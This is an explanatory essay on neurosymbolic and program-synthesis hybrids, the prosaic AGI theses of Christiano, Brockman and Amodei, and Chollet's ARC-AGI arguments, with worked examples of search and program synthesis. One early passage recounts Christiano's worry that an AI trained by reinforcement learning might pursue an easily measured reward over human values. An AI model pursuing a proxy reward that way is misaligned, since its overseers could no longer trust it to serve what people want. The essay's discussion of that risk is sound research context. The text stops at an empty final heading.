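# Neurosymbolic and program-synthesis hybrids and the prosaic AGI theses

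## The two prosaic theses and the systems that test them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI system able to do or learn roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers disagree about how to build one. Most of the money goes into deep learning, in which engineers train a large neural network on a great deal of data and what it learns is stored in its numerical parameters. Some researchers, most prominently François Chollet, think that general intelligence also needs explicit programs and a search procedure that finds the right program for each task. A system that combines the two approaches is called a hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system.

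If a hybrid reached AGI first, both sides could claim to have been right. People who had said that deep learning would be enough could point to the hybrid's neural network, while those who had said that deep learning lacked something could point to its program search. Which side had a fair claim would depend on exactly what each had predicted, and these predictions have been more confident than clear.

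### Christiano's definition

The word "prosaic" comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want. He later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). In November 2016, Christiano described prosaic AGI as a system that could replicate human behaviour without "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works.

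Christiano thought the builders of such a system would still learn which architecture works, how best to optimise it and which tricks reduce the noise in training, but he counted all of this as detail. He also suggested that the system might couple a large neural network, for the fast part of human thinking, to simple computational mechanisms such as short-term and long-term memory. So even the original sketch included mechanisms besides a network, and its only restriction on them was that they be "simple".

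Christiano wanted to show that alignment research need not wait until people knew what powerful AI would look like. If known methods might be enough to build it, researchers perhaps knew already and could start at once. He thought that what they would still learn on the way to prosaic AGI would not make the alignment problem much more approachable, so they would gain little by waiting. He expected developers to train such a system by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and a reward signal strengthens the behavior that scores well. He saw no ready method for getting a system trained that way to pursue human values rather than some easily measured reward.

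Christiano put the probability of prosaic AGI above 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against the possibility, and he thought that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with lots of computation and data had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding of how to think. Although the figure is low, a one-in-ten chance of something this consequential is enough to justify the research priority he was defending.

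### From a possibility to two forecasts

Since then, people have turned the possibility into a forecast, which has two versions that are easily confused. The broad prosaic thesis is that deep learning, scaled up and refined in ordinary ways, will reach AGI, whatever the architecture or training data. The narrow prosaic thesis is that language models, scaled up and trained further, will reach AGI. Scaling up means using larger networks, more data and more computation. The labels "broad" and "narrow" are used here for convenience, not by the theses' defenders. Because language models are a product of deep learning, anyone who holds the narrow thesis must also accept the broad one, but someone can hold the broad thesis and still believe that language models will not reach AGI.

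Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, flatly defends the narrow thesis. In April 2026 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate about how far text models can go was over: "it is going to go to AGI". OpenAI had just given up its video generation product, built on its Sora models, to concentrate computing power on the GPT series. Brockman uses "text" loosely, counting speech and image generation as part of the same GPT technology and treating only Sora as a separate branch. Asked whether OpenAI might miss something by this choice, he answered "absolutely, yes", and said that the field forces one to bet. The decision therefore supports the thesis less strongly than his statement does, since a company short of computing power can drop a line of research without any reason to think it would have failed. The Decoder, reporting the interview, noted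 that the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, both argue that language models alone will not be enough.

For the broad thesis there is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017 under the title "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Language models had no special place in it, since robotics and game-playing systems were live candidates at the time. According to the hypothesis, clever new methods matter little and about seven things matter a lot: the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps giving useful signal as training grows, and two technical conditions that keep the arithmetic stable. Amodei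 put 90% on reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Most of his remaining doubt about the technology concerned work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. (Anthropic builds language models, so Amodei's company is betting on the narrow thesis as well. His stated reasons are the broad ones.)

Patel raised an objection with Amodei that he attributed to Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton's argument, as Patel paraphrased it, was that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and purpose-built practice environments to learn how to use Excel. Amodei agreed that models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any person sees. He suggested that training a model corresponds to something between human evolution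 and an individual's learning, since a brain starts with a great deal of structure and a model starts from random numbers. But he called the difference a genuine puzzle and only guessed that it would not matter. Much of the case for hybrids starts from this gap between how much data models and people need to learn.

LeCun rejects the narrow thesis outright. In a May 2025 interview, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human-level AI will not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet on them "complete BS". He wants to build world models instead, which learn from video, images, audio and other data to predict what the world will be like after an action, and can use those predictions to plan. Language Log describes his proposal as a form of self-supervised learning, in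 which a network learns by predicting parts of its own data, as language models also do.

So LeCun's alternative is still deep learning, and Scott Alexander classifies it the same way in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He reads LeCun as expecting AGI from deep learning without language models, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, as expecting it from deep learning combined with something else. On this reading, Marcus denies both theses. Alexander pictures the history of AI as an evolutionary tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI will share with today's language models. On the narrow thesis, the shared ancestor is at least as recent as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind these models. On the broad thesis, it may be as old as the start of modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. LeCun is harder to place on this tree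 because he also says that world models need a new approach, which could be too new to count as an ordinary refinement.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses a third formulation. It assumes that the "current paradigm" will continue, which it defines as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capability, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently. One of its two main examples is a go-playing system that combined deep networks with a tree search through possible moves, and the plan also includes the tools and surrounding software that developers attach to language models. The assumption would be false if progress stalled before AI reached dangerous capabilities or if a new paradigm displaced the current one. This claim is more cautious than either prosaic thesis because it concerns which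 methods will dominate, based on evidence reaching to 2030, and does not promise that they will lead to AGI. It also accommodates hybrids more readily, since DeepMind's paradigm already includes a network joined to a search procedure, whereas the broad thesis as worded above leaves open whether such a system counts.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dispute a stricter claim than any of these, that scaling a single model is enough. They argue for many specialised agents, with a router that sends each task to the right one. Their derivation assumes that the router makes negligible errors, which leaves out much of the difficulty. In any case, neither prosaic thesis requires AGI to be a single model.

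### Networks and programs

A neural network is a large mathematical formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. The simplest relative is a straight line, y = ax + b. With a = 24.578 and b = 3.87, to take the values in Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, the line gives a definite prediction of y for every x, and other values give other predictions. For a line one can calculate the best values directly. A modern network has billions of parameters, and nobody can. Deep learning uses gradient descent instead, which repeats one small correction for every parameter θ:

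θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

Here L is the error on the training data, ∂L/∂θ is how fast that error rises as θ rises, and η is a small step size. Each step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and after enough steps the error is usually small. The error has to change smoothly as the parameters change, because otherwise there is no slope to follow.

A language model is a network trained by gradient descent to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Developers call this phase pre-training. In the second phase, reinforcement learning, the model practises solving problems in many different contexts, as Brockman explained to Kantrowitz. A reasoning model is a language model that learned in this second phase to write a long chain of thought before answering. Amodei told Patel that scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of the time spent on reinforcement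 learning, so each doubling adds about the same number of points.

Pre-training can produce abilities that nobody put in on purpose. Amodei recalled that an early model, given a list of house prices and floor areas, continued the pattern. It was in effect fitting a line, though not very well, to numbers it had not been trained on.

In symbolic AI, the older tradition, people write knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules, which a computer applies exactly. A program is knowledge in this form. To find an unknown program, or a winning move in chess, the computer uses discrete search, in which it generates candidates and checks them one at a time. Gradient descent does not work directly on such a problem because programs do not vary continuously. Changing a single symbol may make a program do something entirely different or fail to run. Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program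 that meets a specification or reproduces a set of examples.

### One puzzle, solved twice

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks test both traditions on the same problems. In 2019 he defined intelligence as, roughly, how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. The puzzles therefore supply very little experience. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* describes one in which the solver studies two pairs of images, identifies the rule that turns the first image of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new image. Here is an invented example, smaller than the real ones, in which 0 is an empty cell and every other digit is a colour.

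```
example 1             example 2             test
0 0 3     3 3 3       0 0 0     0 0 0       7 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0       2 0 0  →  2 2 2       0 0 4  →  ? ? ?
0 5 0     5 5 5       0 0 0     0 0 0       0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

Every coloured cell spreads along its row, so the answer has a row of 7s, a row of 4s and an empty row. The first example alone would also fit the rule "fill only the top and bottom rows", but the second example excludes it. In the programming language Python the rule takes three lines:

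```
for row in grid:
    colour = max(row)
    row[:] = [colour] * len(row)
```

For each row of the grid, the program finds the largest number (the colour, if there is one) and writes it into every cell of that row. Anyone who knows the language can read the rule from the code, and the same three lines work on a grid thirty cells wide.

A network can also represent this rule. A very small one could have nine inputs, one for each cell, nine outputs, and a weight on each of the 81 connections between them. Each output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The network solves the puzzle if the weight is 1 where the input and output cells are in the same row, and 0 everywhere else. The rule is then stored as 27 ones and 54 zeros. The concept of a row is not explicit in these numbers. A patient reader could work it out from them, but patience is not enough when a network has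 billions of parameters.

Gradient descent would never find those 81 numbers from the two examples. It changes each weight in proportion to the input on its connection. The top-left cell, which holds the 7 in the test, is empty in both examples, and so is the cell that holds the 4, so the weights leading out of those cells never change. If all the weights start at zero, training removes the error on both examples, but the network then outputs a blank grid for the test.

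Nobody would enter a network this crude in a competition. A large model that has already trained on millions of other grids, or on much of the written internet, starts with weights that reflect rows, lines and colours, and those weights may need only a small adjustment. The difficulty with the program is finding it. Suppose a language for grid puzzles has 20 basic operations and a program is a sequence of them. There are 64 million programs of six steps, and a computer that checks a million a second can check them all in about a minute. There are about ten trillion programs of ten steps, and the same computer would need roughly four months.

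## Four kinds of hybrid and how each one works

The program counts at the end of the previous section follow the formula k^d, where k is the number of operations and d is the number of steps. With 100 operations and six steps, there are 100^6, or 10^12, possible programs, and a computer that checks a million a second would need about eleven and a half days to check them all.

A neural network can shorten the search by predicting which operations are likely. If the search keeps only the network's five highest-rated operations at each step, 5^6 = 15,625 programs remain, which the computer can check in about a sixtieth of a second. But the search fails if the right operation falls outside the top five at any step. If the right operation is in the top five with probability 0.9 at each step, independently, the search succeeds with probability 0.9^6, or 53%. Keeping ten operations at each step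 leaves a million programs, which take about a second to check. If that raises the probability at each step from 0.9 to 0.97, the search succeeds 83% of the time. Designers can also avoid a fixed cutoff by trying programs in order of estimated probability, so that a bad prediction slows the search but doesn't necessarily make it fail.

The other way to shrink k^d is to make d smaller. Suppose someone adds ten operations to the language, each equivalent to two old ones, and the six-step program now takes three steps. There are 110^3 programs of that length, about 1.3 million. Each step is harder to guess because there are more operations to choose from, but halving the number of steps still makes the search smaller overall.

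The hybrids researchers have built to use one or both of these savings fall into four kinds, here called guided search, program-writing models, internal search and learned symbolic models. One way to tell them apart is by what would be left of each system without its symbolic part.

### Guided search

In guided search, a network proposes or ranks the steps of an explicit search algorithm. The most famous example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at go. Board games have the same counting problem as programs, with k legal moves in each position and d moves to look ahead.

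AlphaGo began by learning from thousands of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and it beat the version that had defeated the champion by 100 games to 0, according to Google DeepMind (2017). AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, a network with parameters θ takes a position s and returns two things:

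(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p gives a probability for every legal move, and v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. To choose a move, ordinary software builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating a short routine:

1. Start from the current position and follow moves down through the part of the tree already built.
2. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree and run the network on it to get p and v.
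3. Carry v back up the path and update the average value of each move along it.

After many repetitions, the software plays the move that it has tried most often. In the first step it prefers moves with a high average value, a high probability from the network and few visits so far. The usual formula, PUCT, gives each move the score

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value, P its probability, n its visits, N the visits to all moves in that position and c a constant. Suppose move A has Q = 0.5, P = 0.6 and eight visits, and move B has Q = 0.4, P = 0.3 and one visit. With c = 1, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.85, so the next repetition tries B, although A has looked better up to now.

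The network learns from this search. AlphaZero plays a whole game against itself, and afterwards gradient descent reduces the error

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The result of the game is z, and π is the share of the visits that the search gave to each move. Since the search usually chooses better than the network's first impression does, the network learns to predict what the search would have preferred. The next search then starts from better guesses.

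AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the champion chess program at the time, examined 70 million. These counts exaggerate the saving in computation, because running AlphaZero's large network on a position took far more arithmetic than Stockfish's evaluation did. People gave AlphaZero no chess knowledge except the rules. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest.

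Without the tree search, such a system is a network that plays its top-ranked move. A later experiment suggests that this is still a strong player. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a language model entirely on game records and positions written as text. It reached a chess rating of 2923 without search and 3209 with 2,000 repetitions of the tree search. With that gap, the version with search should score about 84% of the points against the version without it. The higher rating is a rough estimate because the researchers fitted it to a scale for fast games, and the version with search was too slow to play at that speed.

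They also used the model to determine the legal moves and the position after each move, so their chess search needed no hand-written rules. The model's chosen move was legal in 99.9% of puzzle positions and in 99.6% of randomly generated boards unlike any real game. Only the search procedure was still symbolic. But the model had learned its evaluations from Stockfish, which is itself a search program, and AlphaZero's network learned from AlphaZero's own search. Removing search during play leaves most of the skill because these networks were trained on the results of search.

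### Program-writing models

In a program-writing model, a language model writes a complete program and ordinary software runs it. Take the grid puzzle from the previous section, in which each coloured cell spreads along its row. The software gives the model the two examples, and the model might begin with this attempt:

```
for row in grid:
    colour = row[-1]
    row[:] = [colour] * len(row)
```

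The program copies the last cell of each row into the whole row. The software runs it on the first example, where the program gets the top row right but turns the bottom row, 0 5 0, into zeros. The software adds the expected row and the actual row to the model's input, and the model writes a new version. If the model changes `row[-1]` to `max(row)`, the program passes both examples and the loop stops. Otherwise the loop continues until a version passes or the budget runs out.

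The model learned its parameters earlier, from a great deal of human text and code, and they stay fixed during the task. The only task-specific information it has is the text in its context. People supply the programming language, the software that runs the programs, the tests and the retry loop.

Running the programs also makes it worthwhile to try many of them. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, 200 attempts contain at least one correct program 98% of the time. A good test finds that program, which somebody would otherwise have to pick out from 200 that are nearly all wrong. Attempts by the same model are rarely independent, so real gains are smaller.

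DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, used a more elaborate filter. According to Swarat Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, it used another network to generate extra test inputs, grouped the programs that behaved alike on them, and took one program from each group. In other systems, the model revises as it goes. SWE-agent lets a language model edit files, move around a software project and run its tests over many rounds. FunSearch and its successor, AlphaEvolve, use an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a pool of programs and uses a language model to produce new ones from them.

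Chaudhuri puts AlphaCode, SWE-agent and FunSearch under neural-guided search, together with systems that choose a program's operations one at a time. There is a good reason to do so, since a language model also writes its program token by token, ranking the options at each step. The difference is how much of the search happens outside the network. AlphaZero looks at thousands of continuations before it makes one move, whereas a good program-writing model may need only a handful of attempts. In the best case, Chaudhuri notes, a language model writes the whole program and no explicit search is needed. He adds that this works for programs of a familiar type, and he calls the generation of entirely novel program structures a hard open problem. (The most recent systems he cites date from 2024.)

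Without the symbolic part, the language model can still write the same first program or fill in the test grid directly, but it gets no feedback that the bottom row is wrong.

### Internal search

A reasoning model may do something similar without outside software. In its chain of thought, it writes down a rule, tests it on an example and, if the rule fails, writes another. People disagree about whether this is search.

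Schultz and colleagues trained a model to write out chess search trees as text. They chose the search algorithm themselves, so it is fairly clear which one the text follows. Each tree lists the most promising moves, the position after each move, the best replies and the values of those replies, then carries the values back to the starting position. They further trained their game-playing model on many such trees, with values taken from Stockfish. The model could then write a tree and its final choice in one response, without running a search program. In one position, it first rated a move to d6 highest, but after following its top three candidates one step further, it found the only winning move, a capture on g6. Its trees had the requested structure in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better when it could write larger ones.

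Reinforcement learning rewards an ordinary reasoning model for right answers and strengthens whatever patterns of trying and checking led to them, without anyone choosing an algorithm. The resulting chain of thought generates candidates, tests them and drops the ones that fail, and longer chains often do better. This can reasonably be called search if search is defined by what it does.

If search is defined as an algorithm, a chain of thought doesn't fully qualify. A search algorithm records what it has tried and follows a rule for what to try next, so we can know in advance which candidates it will cover. A chain of thought may try one idea twice and skip an obvious one. Its checks are also less reliable, because a reasoning model compares two grids by making another prediction, which can be wrong, while ordinary software compares them correctly.

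If k^d comes to a trillion possible programs and the last of thirty candidate rules a model writes down is right, the written text contains a search over only thirty candidates. The network's learned estimate of which rules are plausible excluded nearly all the others before it wrote anything, so the learned guessing matters far more than the written search.

Internal search has no separate symbolic part to remove. One can only stop the model from writing a chain of thought, which makes it answer immediately and usually less well on hard problems. Schultz and colleagues reserve the term "neurosymbolic" for systems in which an outer program runs the search.

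### Learned symbolic models

A learned symbolic model stores what it learns as a program, whereas the systems described so far store it in a network's parameters. The clearest example is DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020). It starts with a few basic operations and a set of tasks, each given by a handful of examples, and builds its own domain-specific language, a small programming language suited to one kind of task. It does this in a three-phase cycle that Ellis and colleagues compare loosely to waking and sleeping.

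**Wake.** For each task x, the system looks for the program ρ that has the highest probability given the task and the current library L of operations:

P(ρ | x, L) ∝ P(x | ρ) · P(ρ | L)

The first factor on the right measures how well the program accounts for the examples. In simple cases it is 1 if the program reproduces them and 0 if it doesn't. The second factor is larger for programs that are short when written with the library. A network ranks the candidates, and the search tries them in that order.

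**Abstraction.** The system looks for pieces shared by the programs it has found. These pieces may be hidden, so it also considers other ways of writing the same programs. For example, it extracted the operation "do this to every element", which programmers know as `map`, from one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. The system adds a piece to the library if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the programs.

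**Dreaming.** The system makes up new problems by combining library operations at random and running the resulting programs. It solves these problems with the same search it uses in the wake phase, then trains the network to predict the solutions. Half of the training data comes from made-up problems and half from real tasks already solved.

DreamCoder learned to sort lists by building up its library in steps. It first learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest number, then used that to find the nth largest. With this last operation in the library, the sorting program needs only five function calls. It takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. DreamCoder found this program in under ten minutes. Written in the original operations, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to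 find it.

Ellis and colleagues point out that the difficulty of the search is roughly its breadth raised to the power of its depth, which is k^d again. The library reduces depth by making programs shorter, but every operation added to it gives the search one more option at each step. The system needs the network to bring the breadth back down. There are usually only 100 to 200 real tasks, too few to train the network on their own, so the system also makes up its own tasks. When the researchers removed either the network or the library, the system solved fewer new tasks. The loss was largest in drawing pictures and planning block towers, where the full system solved nearly everything and no reduced version or rival method got past 60%.

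On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. It also learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, working out vector arithmetic along the way. These results are impressive for so few examples, but the problems are small, and researchers chose the tasks and the starting operations for each subject. Starting with little more than the basic operations of a 1959 programming language, DreamCoder took about five days on 64 processors to learn to solve 20 beginners' exercises.

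DreamCoder needs its programs to solve any task, because its network only ranks library operations. Without the network, the system still works but is slower and weaker. In a program-writing model, the language model is the essential part. It can work without the software, but the software is useless without it.

Learned programs can also contain numbers fitted to data. One that Chaudhuri describes classes a laboratory mouse's behaviour as sniffing another mouse if the two are close together or, failing that, if their accelerations are similar. Its accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a comparable neural network. To find the program, the method filled the gaps in each unfinished program with small neural networks, trained them and used the resulting error to estimate whether the program was worth finishing. The final program contained no networks. Symbolic descent, which Chollet's laboratory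 Ndea is developing, has the similar but more ambitious aim of replacing gradient descent altogether.

### Other ways to sort them

The table sets the four kinds side by side.

| Kind | What is learned | What people write | What the system searches | What is left without the symbolic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search | A network that ranks steps and judges positions | The search procedure and usually the rules | Sequences of moves or steps | A network that takes its top-ranked step |
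| Program-writing model | A language model | The programming language, the tests and the retry loop | Whole programs | A language model that cannot run its code |
| Internal search | A language model, including its habits of checking | The training problems and the way of marking them | Candidate answers, if this counts as search | No separate part to remove |
| Learned symbolic model | Programs, often with a network to guide the search | The starting operations and the search procedure | Programs and ways to rewrite them | Nothing that can solve a task |

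The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted hybrids differently in *The Third AI Summer* (2022), by how the neural and symbolic parts connect. His taxonomy has six classes:

- a plain network whose input and output are symbols, such as words
- a symbolic program that calls a network as a subroutine
- a network that turns raw input, such as an image, into symbols for a separate reasoning program
- a network trained on examples that a symbolic program has produced
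- a network whose structure comes from symbolic rules
- a network that calls a symbolic reasoning program when it needs one

Kautz gives AlphaGo as an example of a symbolic program that calls a network. By that criterion, DreamCoder belongs in the same class because its program search also calls a network to guide it, although AlphaGo learns network parameters and DreamCoder learns largely a library of code. The taxonomy also splits the models that write programs. FunSearch goes with AlphaGo because an outer program calls the language model, while a coding agent that decides when to run a test goes in the last class. An ordinary reasoning model counts as a plain network with words as input and output. The chess model that wrote out search trees would go with the networks trained on a symbolic program's output.

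In *Neurosymbolic Programming*, Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues (2021) include a system in the field if the program it produces combines symbolic and neural components, or if it finds its program by using gradient descent together with symbolic search. A symbolic component is one whose workings, or at least whose intended behaviour, people can state in symbols, while a neural component is an adjustable black box with no such description. DreamCoder qualifies because of how it searches, although its finished programs are usually purely symbolic. They exclude networks that only imitate a computer's memory, because no one can break such a network down into parts with understandable jobs. They mention AlphaGo as an example of deep learning.

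In his later survey, Chaudhuri counts SWE-agent and similar systems as hybrids because they run the code they generate and use the results. He sorts methods into five classes: neural-guided search; the discovery of reusable components, which includes DreamCoder's library; methods that approximate programs with smooth functions so that gradient descent can work on them; methods that train a network and then copy its behaviour into a program; and methods that use programs to help train a network. The last three hardly appear in the debate about AGI, but they show that gradient descent and program search can be combined in ways other than alternating between them.

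Other people use the word more loosely still. Course slides from UNC Charlotte introduce neuro-symbolic AI in a lecture about language models that call tools for jobs they do badly themselves, such as arithmetic. Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, teaches it as the pairing of language models with solvers, which are programs that settle logical problems exactly. Kautz's research page at the University of Virginia, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, describes the work as giving language models formal reasoning tools and lists his 2025 paper "Tools Are All You Need". Scientific American called neurosymbolic AI the hottest buzzword in town and reported a surge of papers since about 2021. Belle and Marcus consider these approaches the most promising path and reject the idea that scaling is all you need, but even they call the field a "broad church".

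The word "neurosymbolic" therefore covers both a chatbot with a calculator and a system like DreamCoder, which stores what it has learned as code. Someone who says that AGI will have to be neurosymbolic may mean only that it will use tools, which few defenders of deep learning would dispute. If they mean that AGI's knowledge will mostly take the form of programs, they disagree with both prosaic theses.

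## Chollet's position and how it changed

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argues for program search in four steps. First, he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Second, he claims that networks trained by gradient descent only interpolate between examples they have already seen. Third, he claims that a truly new task calls for a new combination of discrete rules. Fourth, he concludes that AI needs program search, with deep learning to keep the computation manageable. Each step faces a serious objection, and both Chollet's answers and his conclusion have changed since 2019.

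### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks. Developers can buy skill with more data or more built-in knowledge, so a system that plays superb chess may be unable to learn anything else. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns what it has into new skills. Without its averages and weights, his formula is roughly

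intelligence ≈ skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is higher the further the task goes beyond the training examples. Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no general procedure can calculate, so nobody can work them out for a real system. The ARC-AGI puzzles are a practical substitute. They give every solver the same few examples. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) explains that the puzzles assume only concepts children typically have before the age of four, such as objects and counting.

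The formula adds priors to experience. Amodei's suggestion that pre-training partly plays the role of evolution would therefore not improve a language model's score, since it only moves knowledge from one column to the other. (By the same accounting, what people inherit from evolution counts against them.)

In a June 2024 interview, Patel asked Chollet whether automating most jobs requires AGI in this sense. A system with the skills for every existing job would transform the economy, even if it had learned them inefficiently. Chollet replied in a talk that October by comparing skill to a road network, which takes you only between places it already connects, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect new ones. This is a good answer for work that keeps presenting unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show how much work is like that.

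The definition also can't refute a forecast by itself. Someone could accept Chollet's definition and predict that larger networks will also become efficient learners. Belief in scaling deep learning to AGI therefore doesn't require a definition based on skill, although Mike Knoop, who gave the October talk with Chollet, said that it assumes one. To rule out the prediction about larger networks, Chollet needs a claim about what networks can do.

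### Interpolation

In the talk, published as *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), Chollet described a language model as a database of small programs, each of which turns one kind of prompt into a suitable response. Given a prompt, the model retrieves one or more of these programs and applies them. Because it has too few parameters to store every program separately, training forces it to build new programs from pieces of old ones, which helps it generalise a little. On this account, larger models do better on exams because they have memorised more of the tasks.

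Chollet's evidence was a set of easy problems that models failed when the details were unusual. He said that models could decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, only for the shifts common in online examples. He also said that they could correctly answer how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has M sisters (M + 1, since Alice counts), but only for familiar numbers. He called this a limitation of "all deep learning", not just of language models.

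Later models got better at such questions. The *Future of AI* chapter of Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, attributes improvements of this kind to manual fixes. It says more than 25,000 people are employed full time to review failures and supply better answers, and compares the work to whack-a-mole because a slightly altered prompt can still make a repaired model fail. This explanation is plausible for famous trick questions, but outsiders can rarely check it because developers don't publish their training data.

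A deeper objection draws on Chollet's own account of compression. A general rule for addition takes less space to store than a million separate sums, so the pressure that makes a model generalise a little might, with more data, make it find the rule. Patel argued similarly that interpolation might become general intelligence with enough scale. Chollet answered that the models of 2024 had not reached that point. A true model of addition gives the exact answer for any numbers, and he said that a transformer trained on the whole internet still could not add reliably. But this failure in 2024 doesn't show that gradient descent can never find such a rule.

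He had also told Patel that he would change his mind if language models could adapt on the fly to truly novel tasks. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on unpublished ARC-AGI puzzles, and Chollet accepted that it could adapt to novelty. Simon Willison quotes him attributing this to a search through possible chains of thought. Yet two months earlier, Knoop had said that o1, the previous model in that line, stayed within the broader paradigm of putting more into the training data, and had listed it among the approaches that could not beat ARC.

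Since then, Chollet's premise has applied only to networks that answer without any search or further training. This narrower premise is easier to defend, but it no longer covers all deep learning, because o3 was also trained with gradient descent.

### Recombining rules

Chollet's third step depends on a distinction between two kinds of abstraction. In the continuous kind, a system merges similar things into a prototype, as in recognising a face. In the discrete kind, it finds exactly the same structure in two programs and keeps that structure as a reusable part, as DreamCoder did when it extracted `map` from two list-processing programs. Chollet thinks that all cognition combines the two kinds and that transformers are good only at the continuous one. He argues that solving an unfamiliar puzzle requires assembling known parts in a new order, and that similarity to old puzzles is a poor guide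 to that order.

Test-time training is an awkward case for this argument. Before answering, the system runs gradient descent again on the two or three examples in the puzzle, usually after creating more examples by rotating the grids or swapping the colours. This produces a slightly different network for each puzzle, which predicts the answer grid directly without writing a program. In the 2024 ARC Prize contest, which limited each entry to about ten dollars' worth of computation, the team MindsAI reached 55.5% with this method and the ARChitects reached 53.5%. The best single entry that relied on brute-force program search scored 40%.

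Chollet and colleagues reply that test-time training also recombines existing parts. They describe program search as deep recombination of a few general operations, and test-time training as "shallow recombination" of the vast number of specialised functions stored in a network. They also point out that no system that predicted grids with a fixed network had scored above 11%. This is strong evidence that a system must adapt to each puzzle, but much weaker evidence that it must do so with discrete rules, since test-time training adapts by gradient descent. In 2025 ARC Prize gave its first paper award to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's "Less is More", in which a tiny network improves its answer over repeated passes, again without an explicit program.

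The differences between the methods gave Chollet better support. Chollet and colleagues report that program search and direct prediction solved significantly different sets of tasks, so combining them could solve more than either alone. This makes discrete search useful, though not indispensable.

### Paying for the search

If program search is needed, the obstacle is the amount of computation it takes, which grows exponentially, as already explained. Chollet's solution is to have a neural network supply intuition about which programs to try, much as a chess player relies on experience to pick the few moves worth calculating in detail.

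He also uses the example of the Paris metro. Finding a route is a discrete problem, since each station connects only to certain others, but the straight-line direction to your destination on a map is a quick and usually decent guide. Chollet suggests that a network could similarly map all possible grids. The grids along a line from the starting grid to the finished one would suggest the steps of a program. Alternatively, a network could map the programs themselves, so that a search could begin near the promising ones. In October 2024 he said that researchers had only begun to explore these ideas.

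The main difficulty was that guidance had not yet clearly improved results. Ryan Greenblatt had the language model GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and scored 43%, with accuracy rising by about the same amount each time the number of programs doubled. In a talk, Knoop and Chollet estimated that beating ARC-AGI would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. Reaching 100 million from 2,048 takes nearly sixteen doublings, which works out to about 2.7 percentage points per doubling if the target is 85%. Chollet and colleagues conceded in January 2025 that guided program synthesis did not decisively beat brute force, with both scoring in the 40% range on comparable budgets. They said nobody had yet tried using specialist networks to guide each branching decision in the search, and they expected more efficient methods to outperform brute force.

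Writing programs at first worked poorly on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* reports fully correct programs for only 8 of 120 evaluation tasks, even with the strongest models Trelis had sampled. In February 2026, the company Symbolica claimed in *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.28% on the public evaluation tasks when allowed to write and run code. Symbolica's agent was 350 lines of Python, and the same method raised two other models' scores by 10 and 20 percentage points.

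So neural networks can make program search practical, as Chollet expected. But the networks used were general language models, not models specialized for guiding search. The better these models are at writing programs, the less search they need, so it is unclear how much the search contributed to the results.

### Equal partners

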